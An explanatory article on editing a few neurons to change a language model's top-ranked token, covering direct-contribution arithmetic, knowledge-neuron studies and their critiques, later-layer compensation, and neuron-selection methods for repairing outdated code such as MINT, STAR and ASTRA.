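# Editing a Few Neurons to Change a Language Model's Top-Ranked Prediction

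## How a model ranks the next token, and what one neuron adds

Given some text, a language model scores every token, or short piece of text, that could come next. In the simplest setup, the program adds the highest-scoring token to the text and repeats the process. Neuron editing means changing which token scores highest by altering a few of the model's internal units, called neurons. Even a mid-sized model has hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers edit neurons to find out what they contribute and to repair specific mistakes without retraining the whole model.

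Outdated code is a typical mistake of this sort. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with models that learned to program from old versions of software libraries. The Python function `wait_for` used to accept a `loop` parameter, which a later release removed. A model trained before that release still writes a comma where the closing parenthesis now belongs, then passes the removed parameter. The comma is the produced token, which the unedited model ranks first, and the parenthesis is the target token, which the editor wants ranked first.

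### From text to a ranking

Models work on tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 of them. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) also studies a model with whole-word tokens, which has 267,744. Each ranking covers only one token, so it can't separate two answers that begin with the same token. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) notes that this happens with "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" in the Qwen and Llama vocabularies, where the choice between them comes one token later.

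The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of what happens next. Each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, which starts out as the token's own vector. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, also called feed-forward), which handles each position separately. The final stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added, so a later layer can cancel an earlier addition only by adding its opposite.

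The model uses the final vector at the last position to predict the next token. It first normalizes this vector by dividing it by its root mean square, called the scale, and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. It then takes the dot product of the result with one fixed vector per token. This dot product is the token's logit, or raw score. Folding the gain into these fixed vectors gives the tokens' output directions.

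A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. A higher logit always means a higher probability, so logits and probabilities rank the tokens identically. The difference between two tokens' logits also equals the difference between their log-probabilities (*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, 2025). This difference is one token's lead over the other, measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A lead of 2 nats means odds of about seven to one, the conversion that Gao and Gao (2026) give in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. The target is top-ranked when its lead over every other token is positive.

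### What one neuron adds

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers, 458,752 in all. Most current models use gated layers, and for these Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write what a single neuron adds to the residual stream as

Swish(g · x) × (i · x) × w

The vector x is the layer's input at that position, g and i are two learned input vectors, and w is the neuron's write vector. Swish leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps negative ones to slightly below zero. The product of the first two factors is a single number, the activation, which measures how strongly the neuron fires. The write vector is the same for every prompt, so what the neuron adds varies only through the activation.

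Activations in gated layers can be negative, and then the neuron adds the reverse of its write vector, so the write vector alone doesn't show whether a neuron raises or lowers a token. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose write vector lies close to the output direction of "again". Its input weights led them to expect mostly positive activations, which would raise "again". But in about 20 million tokens of text, 67.7% of its activations had a positive first dot product and a negative second one, which lowers "again". The strong activations with an obvious link to the word, such as those on "once" in "once again", occurred when both dot products were negative, which was true of only 17.34% of all activations.

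Write vectors and output directions have the same number of coordinates, so one can compute directly how much a neuron contributes to the lead of a token y over a token p. With activation a, write vector w, output directions u_y and u_p, and final scale s, the formula that Gu and colleagues use is

direct contribution = a × [w · (u_y − u_p)] / s

so that an activation of 2, a dot product of 3 and a scale of 10 add 0.6 to the lead. A neuron that raises both tokens equally contributes nothing, however strongly it fires.

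The same arithmetic works for any component of the model, and the contributions sum to the actual lead. Gao and Gao added up the direct contributions of the starting vector, every attention head (attention layers consist of several heads working in parallel) and every MLP layer. The total matched the model's actual lead with a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. Some contributions offset others. On prompts where the right answer led by 0.68 nats in Qwen, attention in the last six layers contributed +0.66 and the late MLP layers −0.11. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites Oskin's finding that, across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token come to a median of seven times those in its favor. The token can still rank first because its logit only has to be higher than those of the other tokens.

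The practice of interpreting neurons by the tokens they promote goes back to a 2020 paper by Geva, Schuster and colleagues, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They described an MLP layer as a memory with one entry per neuron. A neuron's input weights are the key, which responds to some pattern in the text, and its write vector is the value, which the layer adds in proportion to the response. To test whether keys respond to recognizable patterns, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and had graduate students inspect the 25 text prefixes that activated each one most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as text ending in a time range.

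The second half of the claim held up less consistently. The team ranked the vocabulary by each neuron's write vector and checked whether the top token matched the next token in the training example that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5% of neurons, thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004% but still a small minority. Single neurons also did not usually determine a layer's output. A typical prefix activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any neuron in it.

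In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues moved from tokens to concepts. They split a neuron's effect on a token into a static score, the dot product of the neuron's write vector and the token's output direction, and an input-dependent coefficient, the neuron's activation. Annotators who looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of sampled write vectors could assign 37% of these tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 55.1% in the whole-word model, compared with 16% and 22.7% for random vectors. One GPT-2 vector had "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. Increasing the activation of such a neuron raises "coffee" relative to unrelated words, but much less relative to "tea".

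Researchers still use the key-value reading, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it favorably with the learned dictionaries that many study in place of neurons. Whether a neuron has a single function is a separate question, but in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report one dominant function for most neurons in a recent Qwen model.

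### What the formula leaves out

The direct contribution is an exact measure of what the neuron added to the logits through the direct path in a completed run, but only a first approximation of what would happen if someone changed the neuron.

The main difficulty is that later layers take the changed residual stream as input, so their own additions change too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) demonstrated this by removing one attention layer and observing another compensate. It also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of whichever token ranks first. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds some amount to a logit and a later component that depends on it and subtracts 70% of that amount. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 30% of the early component's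 direct contribution. When they removed attention heads one at a time on ordinary text, the compensation was usually partial but varied greatly from token to token, and it sometimes exceeded the original contribution.

Those experiments remove something, whereas an editor installing a token usually adds something. The more relevant evidence is probably in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, by Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026). They found that in five of seven model families, each layer's addition points partly against the addition of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated directions, −1 exact opposites). When they varied the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2. The formula should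 therefore be most reliable for neurons near the output, and results on GPT-2 may make it look somewhat more reliable than it is in other models.

The direct score can overstate or understate a component's effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which uses a similar score for attention heads, lists cases in which later attention amplifies a contribution, cancels it or reverses its sign. The score also gives no credit to a component whose output favors the answer only after a later MLP layer transforms it.

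The scale moves as well. Whatever an edit adds to the residual stream changes the vector's length, and with it the number that divides every logit. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) separates the two effects into a direct term, computed at the old scale, and an indirect term from the rescaling of everything else. Rushing and Nanda have a formula for a single logit, and it carries over to a lead. If s is the old scale and s′ the new one,

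change in lead = (s/s′ − 1) × old lead + (s/s′) × change in direct contributions

In their experiments, removing a head usually made the scale smaller, which enlarged the remaining logits. They give a rough estimate that this compensates for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. A change of scale alone can widen or narrow a lead but not reverse it, because the scale divides all the logits at a position by the same positive number. There is a slight exception in models whose normalization also adds a constant. The change of scale matters when the editor wants a lead of a particular size.

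The formula also compares only two tokens. Once the target scores higher than the produced token, a third token may be the highest-scoring alternative. Gu and colleagues handle these problems by applying an edit, running the model again and recalculating.

### Coming first is a threshold

Suppose the target token has a probability of 2% and the token the model produces has 60%, and an edit changes these to 40% and 45%. The target's probability has grown twentyfold, but the output is the same. On another prompt, the two probabilities might be 30.0% and 30.1%, and a shift of less than a hundredth of a nat would reverse their order. The average rise in the target's probability is therefore a poor measure of how many outputs an edit has changed.

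A swap also affects later tokens, because each output token becomes part of the input for the next step. In the `wait_for` example, once the closing parenthesis ranks first, the argument list ends before the model writes `loop`.

All this assumes that the program always takes the top-ranked token, which is called greedy decoding and is what Gu and colleagues use in their tests. Many systems instead sample the next token at random according to the probabilities, and then there is no threshold. The edit that took the target from 2% to 40% now changes a good share of the outputs. Even when the target leads by 2 nats, about one in eight of the draws that land on either it or the produced token still goes to the produced token. Temperature, a setting that divides all logits by a constant before softmax, controls how close sampling is to greedy decoding. It doesn't change the ranking, but at low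 values nearly all the probability goes to the top-ranked token.

Even under greedy decoding, slightly rewording the prompt shifts the residual stream and can reverse a lead near zero. Editors therefore require a minimum lead. Gu and colleagues require five logits, or odds of about 148 to one.

### Two goals and two kinds of edit

Displacing the produced token only requires some other token to outrank it, but installing the target requires the target to outrank all 50,256 other tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. In the Python example, lowering the comma's score far enough would displace it, but an equals sign could take its place, and the code still wouldn't run. Installing the target always displaces the produced token, so an experiment that shows only displacement has shown the easier result.

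Raising the target token's logit by one and lowering the produced token's logit by one change the difference between the two equally. But only raising the target's logit also moves it up by one relative to every other token.

An editor can change either the activation or the write vector in the direct-contribution formula. An activation intervention sets or scales the activation during one run and leaves the weights unchanged. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace activations with their averages over a dataset and measure how this changes the lead of one verb form over another, such as "are" over "is". By the direct path, a change Δa in the activation changes the lead by Δa × [w · (u_y − u_p)] / s. The experimenter chooses Δa but can't change the direction of the write vector this way. If that vector doesn't distinguish the two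 tokens, changing the activation can affect the lead only through later layers.

A weight edit changes the neuron itself, usually by adding a vector δ to its write vector, as Gu and colleagues do. The lead then changes by a × [δ · (u_y − u_p)] / s. The editor can choose any direction for δ, so the neuron need not have had anything to do with the target before. It must be active on the prompt, though, because δ adds nothing at zero activation, and a negative activation reverses its effect. Until someone restores the old weights, the edit also changes the residual stream on every other text where the neuron is active, including texts the editor never looked at.

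## Turning neurons up or down

The simplest way to test what a neuron does is to change its activation during a run and look at the new prediction. Experimenters usually multiply the activation by a factor α. A factor of 0 silences the neuron, 2 doubles what it adds, and a negative factor makes it add the reverse. If the neuron contributes c to a lead by the direct path, and the scale and the later layers stay fixed, then

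change in lead = (α − 1) × c

If a neuron contributes 0.5 nats to the top token's 2-nat lead over a rival, zeroing its activation leaves a lead of 1.5 nats, so the ranking doesn't change. Multiplying its activation by −4 instead lowers the lead by 2.5 nats, which puts the rival ahead by 0.5 nats.

Multiplying a neuron's activation can't turn the neuron on if it is inactive on the prompt. The experimenter has to set the activation to a value instead, often one copied from another prompt. Copying the activation between closely matched prompts, such as from "The parent" to "The parents", tests whether the neuron carries the difference between them.

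Copying values from unrelated text removes a component's usual contribution and disturbs the model less than zeroing does. Rushing and Nanda compared three removal methods on an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, using the tokens where the head contributed most. Zeroing the head shrank the final scale on all of these tokens, substituting its average output did so on 98.75%, and copying did so on 90.66%. A smaller scale enlarges all the remaining logits, so zeroing a head sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been adding to it. Copied values vary with the prompt they come from, so *The Hydra Effect* used 15 source prompts.

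### Knowledge neurons

In the best-known early work of this kind, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT fills in blanks rather than continuing a text, so it ranks candidates for the blank in a sentence like "The capital of Ireland is __".

They scored each neuron with a method called integrated gradients. Let a be the neuron's ordinary activation, and let P(v) be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter sets the activation to v. The attribution score is

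score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

where P′ is the slope of P. In practice they averaged the slope over 20 steps between zero and the ordinary activation, then multiplied by a. The slope at the ordinary activation alone could mislead, because the curve may be nearly flat there after a steep rise lower down. Adding up the slopes along the whole path gives the total rise, so the exact integral equals P(a) − P(0). That is the probability the correct answer would lose if one zeroed this neuron and no other. The score takes no account of how far the correct answer leads or which token comes second.

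A neuron can also score highly because of the wording of the prompt. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues used a dataset with about nine phrasings for each type of fact. For each phrasing, they selected the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those selected for more than 70% of the phrasings. They adjusted this percentage for each type of fact until the average number of neurons was between two and five. The final average of 4.13 neurons per fact is partly a result of this adjustment, so it isn't evidence that a fact involves only four neurons.

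The selected neurons were fairly specific, however. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, and two facts of different types shared 0.09. When the team picked neurons by activation alone, those averages were 2.85 and 1.92.

Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. For the neurons picked by activation, the probability fell by 1.47% with zeroing and 1.27% with doubling. These changes are relative, so a 29.03% drop would take a probability of 60% to about 43%, which is often still enough to rank first.

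To replace a fact, the team turned to a weight edit. They changed the write vector of each selected neuron to

new write vector = old write vector − t + 8t′

where t and t′ are the model's word embeddings for the old and new answers. They sampled ten facts of each type that BERT already answered correctly, and assigned each a random new answer of the same kind, such as a different city. To protect other facts, they left out any neuron that at least 10% of the facts of that type shared.

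The edit displaced the old answer from first place in 48.5% of cases. The chosen answer replaced it in 34.4% of cases, and some other token did in 14.1%. When the same edit was applied to an equal number of random neurons, it displaced the old answer in 4.7% of cases, and the chosen answer never ranked first.

This control shows that the choice of neurons mattered, but it is weaker evidence that the chosen neurons had stored the fact. Many random neurons barely activate on any given prompt, so editing their write vectors has little effect. A stricter control would have applied the same edit to unrelated neurons that were equally active.

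Dai and colleagues also tried to erase a whole type of fact by permanently setting the write vectors of 20 neurons to zero. They measured the result by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the correct words. When they targeted places of birth, perplexity rose by 106.6% on those facts and by 1.1% on other types of fact. When they targeted citizenship, the increases were 36.7% and 4.2%. A rise in perplexity, like a fall in probability, doesn't show how many top-ranked answers changed.

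### Large shifts, few reversals

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) base an objection on that gap in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They applied the same search to grammar, which has the advantage that each test has one right word and one clearly wrong one. In a typical pair, BERT has to rank "Carl cures those horses" above "Carl cures that horses".

Using a set of 1,000 such pairs, Niu and colleagues found one neuron for plural words and one for singular words. Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and of plural words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". Most singular words became more likely. The effect did not follow the grammatical rule exactly, since "scattered" also became less likely even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. They concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together.

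The intervention rarely changed which word BERT ranked higher. BERT ranked the right word above the wrong one in 100% of pairs before the intervention and 94.8% after. In three variants of the test, with irregular nouns or an added adjective, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. The test compares only two words, but the wrong word must outrank the right one to become the top prediction. So in the main test, the intervention made the wrong word the top prediction in at most 5.2% of cases.

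For facts, Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues of how often knowledge-neuron editing produced the intended new answer:

| Model | ZsRE dataset | CounterFact dataset |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | 22.51% | 47.86% |
| GPT-J | 11.34% | 1.66% |

The 34.4% that Dai and colleagues reported for BERT lies within this range, but the range is so wide that success in one model is weak evidence of success in another. Niu and colleagues argue that the neurons concentrate a lot of information while "the final decision still lies with the rest of the model". They also reject the word "knowledge" for what the neurons contain and prefer to call it patterns of token expression.

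The figures support the claim about control, at least for zeroing, but they don't show that the neurons are unimportant. By the formula above, zeroing a neuron can reverse a choice only if the neuron contributes more than the entire lead, and "those" probably has a large lead over "that" before "horses". One neuron could supply a good part of that lead, and zeroing it would still leave "those" ahead. A negative factor would have been a stronger test of how far these neurons can move the ranking.

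Dai and colleagues don't seem to have replied directly to the objection. Their original paper had called the edits a proof of concept and suggested that including more neurons would raise the success rate. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) cites the objection and studies features, which are learned directions that can involve many neurons at once. It found that editing features erased private facts better than editing neurons did. Researchers still use knowledge neurons as a baseline, including in the code-repair experiments described later.

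### From "Austin" to "Texas"

A more recent experiment did reverse top-ranked answers, in one test by changing only one neuron. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to link Dallas to Texas and Texas to its capital.

The team scored neurons with RelP, a relative of integrated gradients that takes less compute. RelP treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around the values they take on the given prompt, so it needs only one backward pass through the network. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the resulting gradient. The team took the gradient of the sum of the five highest logits and kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of this sum.

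This left 257 neurons. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions of what activates each one to pick out 23 with especially clear meanings, then sorted those into six groups. The groups were "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three). One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words that end in "un".

They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the top-ranked answer, and the changes fit the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they turned down the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. The team selected one factor for each group, so the experiment shows only that some factor in this range changes the answer on a single prompt, which is a weaker claim than that zeroing the group changes it.

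Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron on more prompts, using 50 questions of the same form. They chose the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, which responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. For most questions, they could switch the top-ranked answer from the capital to the state.

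This reverses the ranking, unlike most of the shifts in the grammar tests. But the new answer, "Texas", is an intermediate result the model needs to get to "Austin", and it takes first place when the last step is weakened. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* gives the same example with features, where suppressing the "capital" step also leaves "Texas" as the answer. Neither experiment shows that an editor could install a different answer of their choice, such as "Boston", by turning the same components up or down.

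The two lines of evidence are compatible. Whether an intervention changes the top-ranked token depends on how large the neuron's contribution is compared with that token's lead, and on whether there is a strong runner-up. In the questions about capitals, the state was evidently a strong runner-up. In the grammar tests, the only rival that counted was an ungrammatical word.

### What scaling can't reach

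Scaling has a further limit, which a small example makes clear. Suppose everything except one neuron stays fixed. Each token's logit then consists of a constant part plus α times what the neuron normally adds to that token. With invented numbers for three tokens:

| Token | Constant part | Neuron's part | Logit at α = 1 | Logit at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 9 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Texas | 11 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
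| Dallas | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

"Austin" ranks first at the neuron's normal strength, and "Texas" overtakes it once α drops below two-thirds. An activation intervention on this neuron can't make "Dallas" rank first at any α, because the neuron adds the same amount to "Dallas" as to "Texas", and "Dallas" starts one point behind "Texas".

Each token's logit is a straight line when plotted against α, and the top-ranked token at a given α is the one whose line is highest there. Most tokens in a large vocabulary never rank first at any α. At extreme values of α, the top-ranked token is the one that the write vector favors or disfavors most, even if it is unrelated to the prompt. For a neuron in the last layer, this is nearly exact, because only the final normalization follows, and it doesn't change the ranking.

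Scaling several neurons by separate factors can make more tokens the top prediction, but the editor can still only recombine vectors fixed during training. Dai and colleagues could insert a randomly chosen city because they rewrote the vectors themselves, whereas doubling the original activations could only strengthen the neurons' existing effects.

### How later layers respond

Later layers also limit what an intervention can do by compensating for it. *The Hydra Effect* measured this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then recorded how the direct contributions of all later layers to the top-ranked token changed.

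Removing a layer in the middle of the network caused later layers to restore about 70% of the logit that the token would otherwise have lost. Part of the recovery came from later attention layers, which contributed more than before. In one example, removing the attention part of layer 18 increased the contribution of attention in layer 20. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit and now lowered it less. The closer the removed layer was to the output, the more of the recovery came from MLP layers rather than attention.

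These experiments removed entire layers, so we can't assume the 70% figure applies to a single neuron. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads and traced the MLP part of the compensation to small sets of neurons. Those sets differed from prompt to prompt, so an editor can't identify the compensating neurons once and switch them off for every prompt.

The next layer also responds when a component is turned up. Patrawala and colleagues found that its correction starts to weaken only once the earlier layer's contribution is more than doubled. The correction also depends on the direction of the increase. They took the fifty directions that contributed most to a layer's output, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance, and estimated how the next layer would respond to a small increase along each one. The responses formed two clusters, one in which the next layer canceled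 roughly the whole increase and another in which it added about half as much again. The same increase in a neuron's activation could therefore be canceled or amplified, depending on the direction of the neuron's write vector.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier work on steering had to raise features to as much as ten times their highest observed value. They did not test the explanation. They also propose looking for directions that the next layer does not change, which would help in choosing neurons if it works.

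Compensation doesn't undermine the reversals that Arora and colleagues observed, because they measured the output of complete runs in which the later layers could respond. Compensation is also unlikely to be the main reason the grammar neurons reversed so few choices, because those neurons are in the tenth and eleventh of BERT's 12 layers, and few layers remain to compensate for them. It is more plausible that the favored word's lead was too large for one neuron to overcome.

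## Choosing which neurons to rewrite

Dai and colleagues picked neurons by how much each contributed to the model's old answer. But a neuron that helps produce that answer isn't necessarily a good one to edit when the goal is to install a chosen token by changing write vectors.

Most of the evidence on which neurons to rewrite comes from three methods by Jian Gu of Monash University and the same three coauthors, all of which aim directly to change the top-ranked token. *Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) introduces MINT, which repairs one wrong token at a time. MINT scores neurons by their contribution to the wrong output, tests a patch on the ten with the best scores, and rewrites them one by one until the target ranks first. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this procedure into STAR, a short training run that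 updates many neurons at once. STAR selects layers before neurons and can correct several wrong tokens together. ASTRA (October 2026) is the method Gu and colleagues applied to the `wait_for` example. It selects neurons by their direct contributions to the lead and calculates a joint patch for all the wrong tokens in an answer.

### Scoring neurons

The simplest score is the size of the activation:

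activation score = |a|

This method ignores what the neuron writes. Gu and colleagues tested it as a variant of MINT and suspect that it favors neurons for common patterns such as code syntax, which fire strongly on almost any program.

MINT and STAR multiply the activation by a gradient:

input × gradient = |a × ∂f/∂a|

Here f is the output to be explained, and ∂f/∂a is how fast f changes with the activation. The "input" is the activation, which feeds into the layer's output matrix. This method resembles integrated gradients but takes less computation because it uses only the slope at the ordinary activation. One forward and one backward pass give the score for every neuron. In MINT, f is the model's output for the produced token alone, so in the Python example, a neuron that raises the outputs for the comma and the closing parenthesis equally would score highly even though it adds nothing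 to the lead.

If there is a second prompt to compare with, the score can use the difference between the two activations:

activation difference × gradient = (a − a′) × ∂f/∂a

In the verb tests of Arora and colleagues, a comes from a prompt such as "The parents", a′ comes from "The parent", and f is how far "are" leads "is". A neuron that fires equally on both prompts scores zero, even if it pushes toward "are" every time. This helps find neurons that detect the plural, but a failed piece of code often has no natural counterpart. In such cases, they set a′ to zero, which gives input × gradient again but keeps the sign.

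RelP, the method that picked out the "Texas" and "say a capital" neurons, uses the same formula with a different slope. When calculating the gradient, it fixes the scale that divides the residual stream, the weights with which attention mixes positions, and the varying factor inside the Swish function at their values on the given prompt. Where a gated layer multiplies two quantities, RelP passes half of the gradient to each to avoid counting their joint effect twice. It beat integrated gradients in almost all settings of the verb tests, but those tests only checked whether the selected neurons could maintain the lead when the experimenters replaced all other activations with averages, not whether the same neurons would be good ones to rewrite.

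ASTRA needs no gradient. Its score is the direct contribution to the lead, without the sign, summed over all the tokens that need correcting:

ASTRA score = Σ |a × [w · (u_y − u_p)] / s|

Each token has its own activation a, produced token p and scale s. Gu and colleagues drop the sign of each contribution because a patch can redirect a neuron that works against the target as easily as one that works for it, and because contributions of opposite sign to different tokens would otherwise cancel.

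### Causing an error and carrying its correction

Apart from the activation score, all of these scores have roughly the same structure. A neuron affects f only through what it adds to the residual stream, so its slope is w · g, where g is the direction in which f increases fastest. Leaving signs aside,

score = a × (w · g)

In ASTRA, g is simply (u_y − u_p) / s, whereas in the gradient scores it also includes effects that pass through later layers. As in the earlier formula for weight edits, adding a vector δ to the write vector changes f by approximately

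effect of the patch = a × (δ · g)

The old write vector w has dropped out, and at a given position g is the same for all neurons in a layer. How much a patch of a given length can achieve therefore depends on how active the neuron is, and not on what it wrote before. Two invented neurons show how far the rankings can diverge:

| | Activation a | w · g | Score | Effect of a patch with δ · g = 0.1 |
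|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Neuron B | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Neuron A's score is six times as high, but the same patch does two and a half times as much in neuron B.

Gu and colleagues measured this divergence on 1,332 repairs, using three code models and tasks in Python and Rust. For each repair, they first calculated the patch that would correct all the wrong tokens if every neuron in the selected layers could change. They called the neurons that contributed most to this patch its natural carriers. They then compared these with the neurons that had the highest ASTRA scores. Each group contained as many neurons as the repair was allowed to change.

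Over all neurons in a layer, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.37 to 0.53, depending on the model and the programming language. They agreed much less on the top-ranked neurons. The overlap between the two top lists (the number of neurons on both divided by the number on either) averaged 0.15 to 0.20 and did not exceed 0.29 in any repair. For lists of equal length, this average means that between a quarter and a third of the neurons on one list are also on the other. Two unrelated lists would have shared about 4%.

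The formulas explain both results. The rankings are correlated because the activation appears in both the score and the effect of the patch. But the highest-scoring neurons also have write vectors that point strongly toward one of the two tokens, which a patch doesn't require. The natural carriers also depend on a protective weight, which reduces the changes to neurons that are often active on unrelated prompts. The patches that ASTRA applied fit this explanation. They were almost perpendicular to the write vectors they changed, with an average cosine of at most 0.058, so they added a new direction to each neuron's output instead of strengthening or weakening the existing one.

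The natural carriers are a reference set derived from ASTRA's own equations, and Gu and colleagues say that they are not a ground truth. Many other sets of neurons could also carry a correction. The low overlap therefore means that a high score is a poor guide to which neurons the equations would use most, but high-scoring neurons may still be repairable. Gu and colleagues measured the overlap only for ASTRA's score. They consider this a favorable case because the score follows the same direct path as the patch, so the gradient scores would presumably overlap less.

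An experiment on a different task tested the two factors separately. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, wanted models to stop reproducing memorized email addresses. They rewrote neurons in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to push parts of each address far down the ranking. Their method takes the 100 most active neurons in a layer and then picks those whose write vectors most favor the unwanted token. They compared it with four other ways of choosing neurons:

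| Choice of neurons | Score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Activation, then write vector | 75.2 |
| Gradient | 71.1 |
| Activation only | 68.8 |
| Write vector only | 22.4 |
| Random | 0 |

The score combines how far the unwanted tokens fell with how many other memorized addresses the model could still reproduce. Choosing neurons by write vector alone scored poorly, probably because many of those neurons were barely active on the prompt. Choosing by activation alone scored almost as well as choosing by gradient. The combined method's small advantage is less certain, because Ashuach and colleagues tuned the method on the same data split they used for the comparison. The experiment also tests only whether an edit displaces tokens, not whether it can put a particular token first.

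### Trying a patch before choosing

MINT already distinguishes the neurons that cause an error from those that can fix it, and it finds the latter by trial. It scores all neurons, simulates a patch on each of the ten with the highest scores, and records the remaining gap between the probability of the produced token and that of the target. MINT then patches the neuron whose simulated patch closed the gap most. If the target still doesn't rank first, it goes on to the next neuron.

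Gu and colleagues tested both steps by replacing them one at a time. They repaired a model on one prompt, then tried related prompts on which the model had produced the same wrong token and should now produce the same target. The table gives the increase in accuracy on these related prompts, in percentage points:

| Choice of neurons | CodeGen-2B | StarCoder2-3B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
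| Input × gradient, then simulation (MINT) | 67.5 | 47.6 | 27.3 |
| Input × gradient, no simulation | 66.4 | 19.7 | 4.0 |
| Activation, then simulation | 55.6 | 61.6 | 30.6 |
| Random, then simulation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Removing the simulation made the repair carry over to far fewer related prompts in two of the three models, but made almost no difference in CodeGen. Choosing neurons by activation alone worked better on related prompts than input × gradient in two models, but had larger effects on unrelated prompts in all three.

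Gu and colleagues report that patching random neurons consistently fixed the original error, but the table shows that the correction hardly ever carried over to related prompts. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, editing random neurons never produced the chosen answer, probably because those edits had a fixed size, whereas MINT adjusts the strength of the patch for each neuron and can compensate for a weak activation. But MINT can't make the neuron active on other prompts, so fixing the original error is a weak test of whether the neurons were well chosen.

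The simulations are slow because each one requires another run of the model. STAR leaves them out, which is partly why it took an average of 1.2 seconds per error, compared with 2.7 for MINT. Gu and colleagues justify omitting the simulations by interpreting the two factors of input × gradient separately. They take the activation to measure how responsible a neuron is for the error, and the gradient to measure how much updating the neuron would help. The formulas above don't support the second interpretation. The gradient describes the effect of changing the activation, and it depends on the old write vector. If the weights change instead, the activation determines how much the neuron can help.

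### Choosing layers

MINT ranks all the neurons in the model together, while STAR and ASTRA first narrow the search to certain layers. For STAR, Gu and colleagues argue that this is needed because normalization and nonlinear steps distort gradients as they pass back through the network, so scores from different layers aren't comparable. STAR switches off each layer in turn and measures how much this changes the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. It then keeps the layers with the largest changes and scores only the neurons in them.

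Choosing layers first helped when STAR could change only a few neurons. On a set of short Python problems, it still fixed a large share of errors this way. When it ranked the neurons of the whole model at once, its success dropped sharply once it could change fewer than about a sixteenth of a layer's neurons. With the largest numbers of neurons, ranking the whole model worked slightly better. The best number of layers was less clear, since using more helped somewhat in two models and hurt somewhat in the third.

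ASTRA also uses the neuron scores to choose which layers to edit. It adds up the scores in each layer and keeps the quarter of the layers with the highest totals, which is 6 of 24 in the smallest model and 8 of 32 in the other two. It never chose a layer in the first 58% of the network, and it chose the last three layers in at least 97% of repairs. Its choice of the layers just before those varied. For example, it used layer 24 in 55.3% of repairs to OpenCoder-8B but in only 1.4% of repairs to OxCoder-9B, which has the same number of layers.

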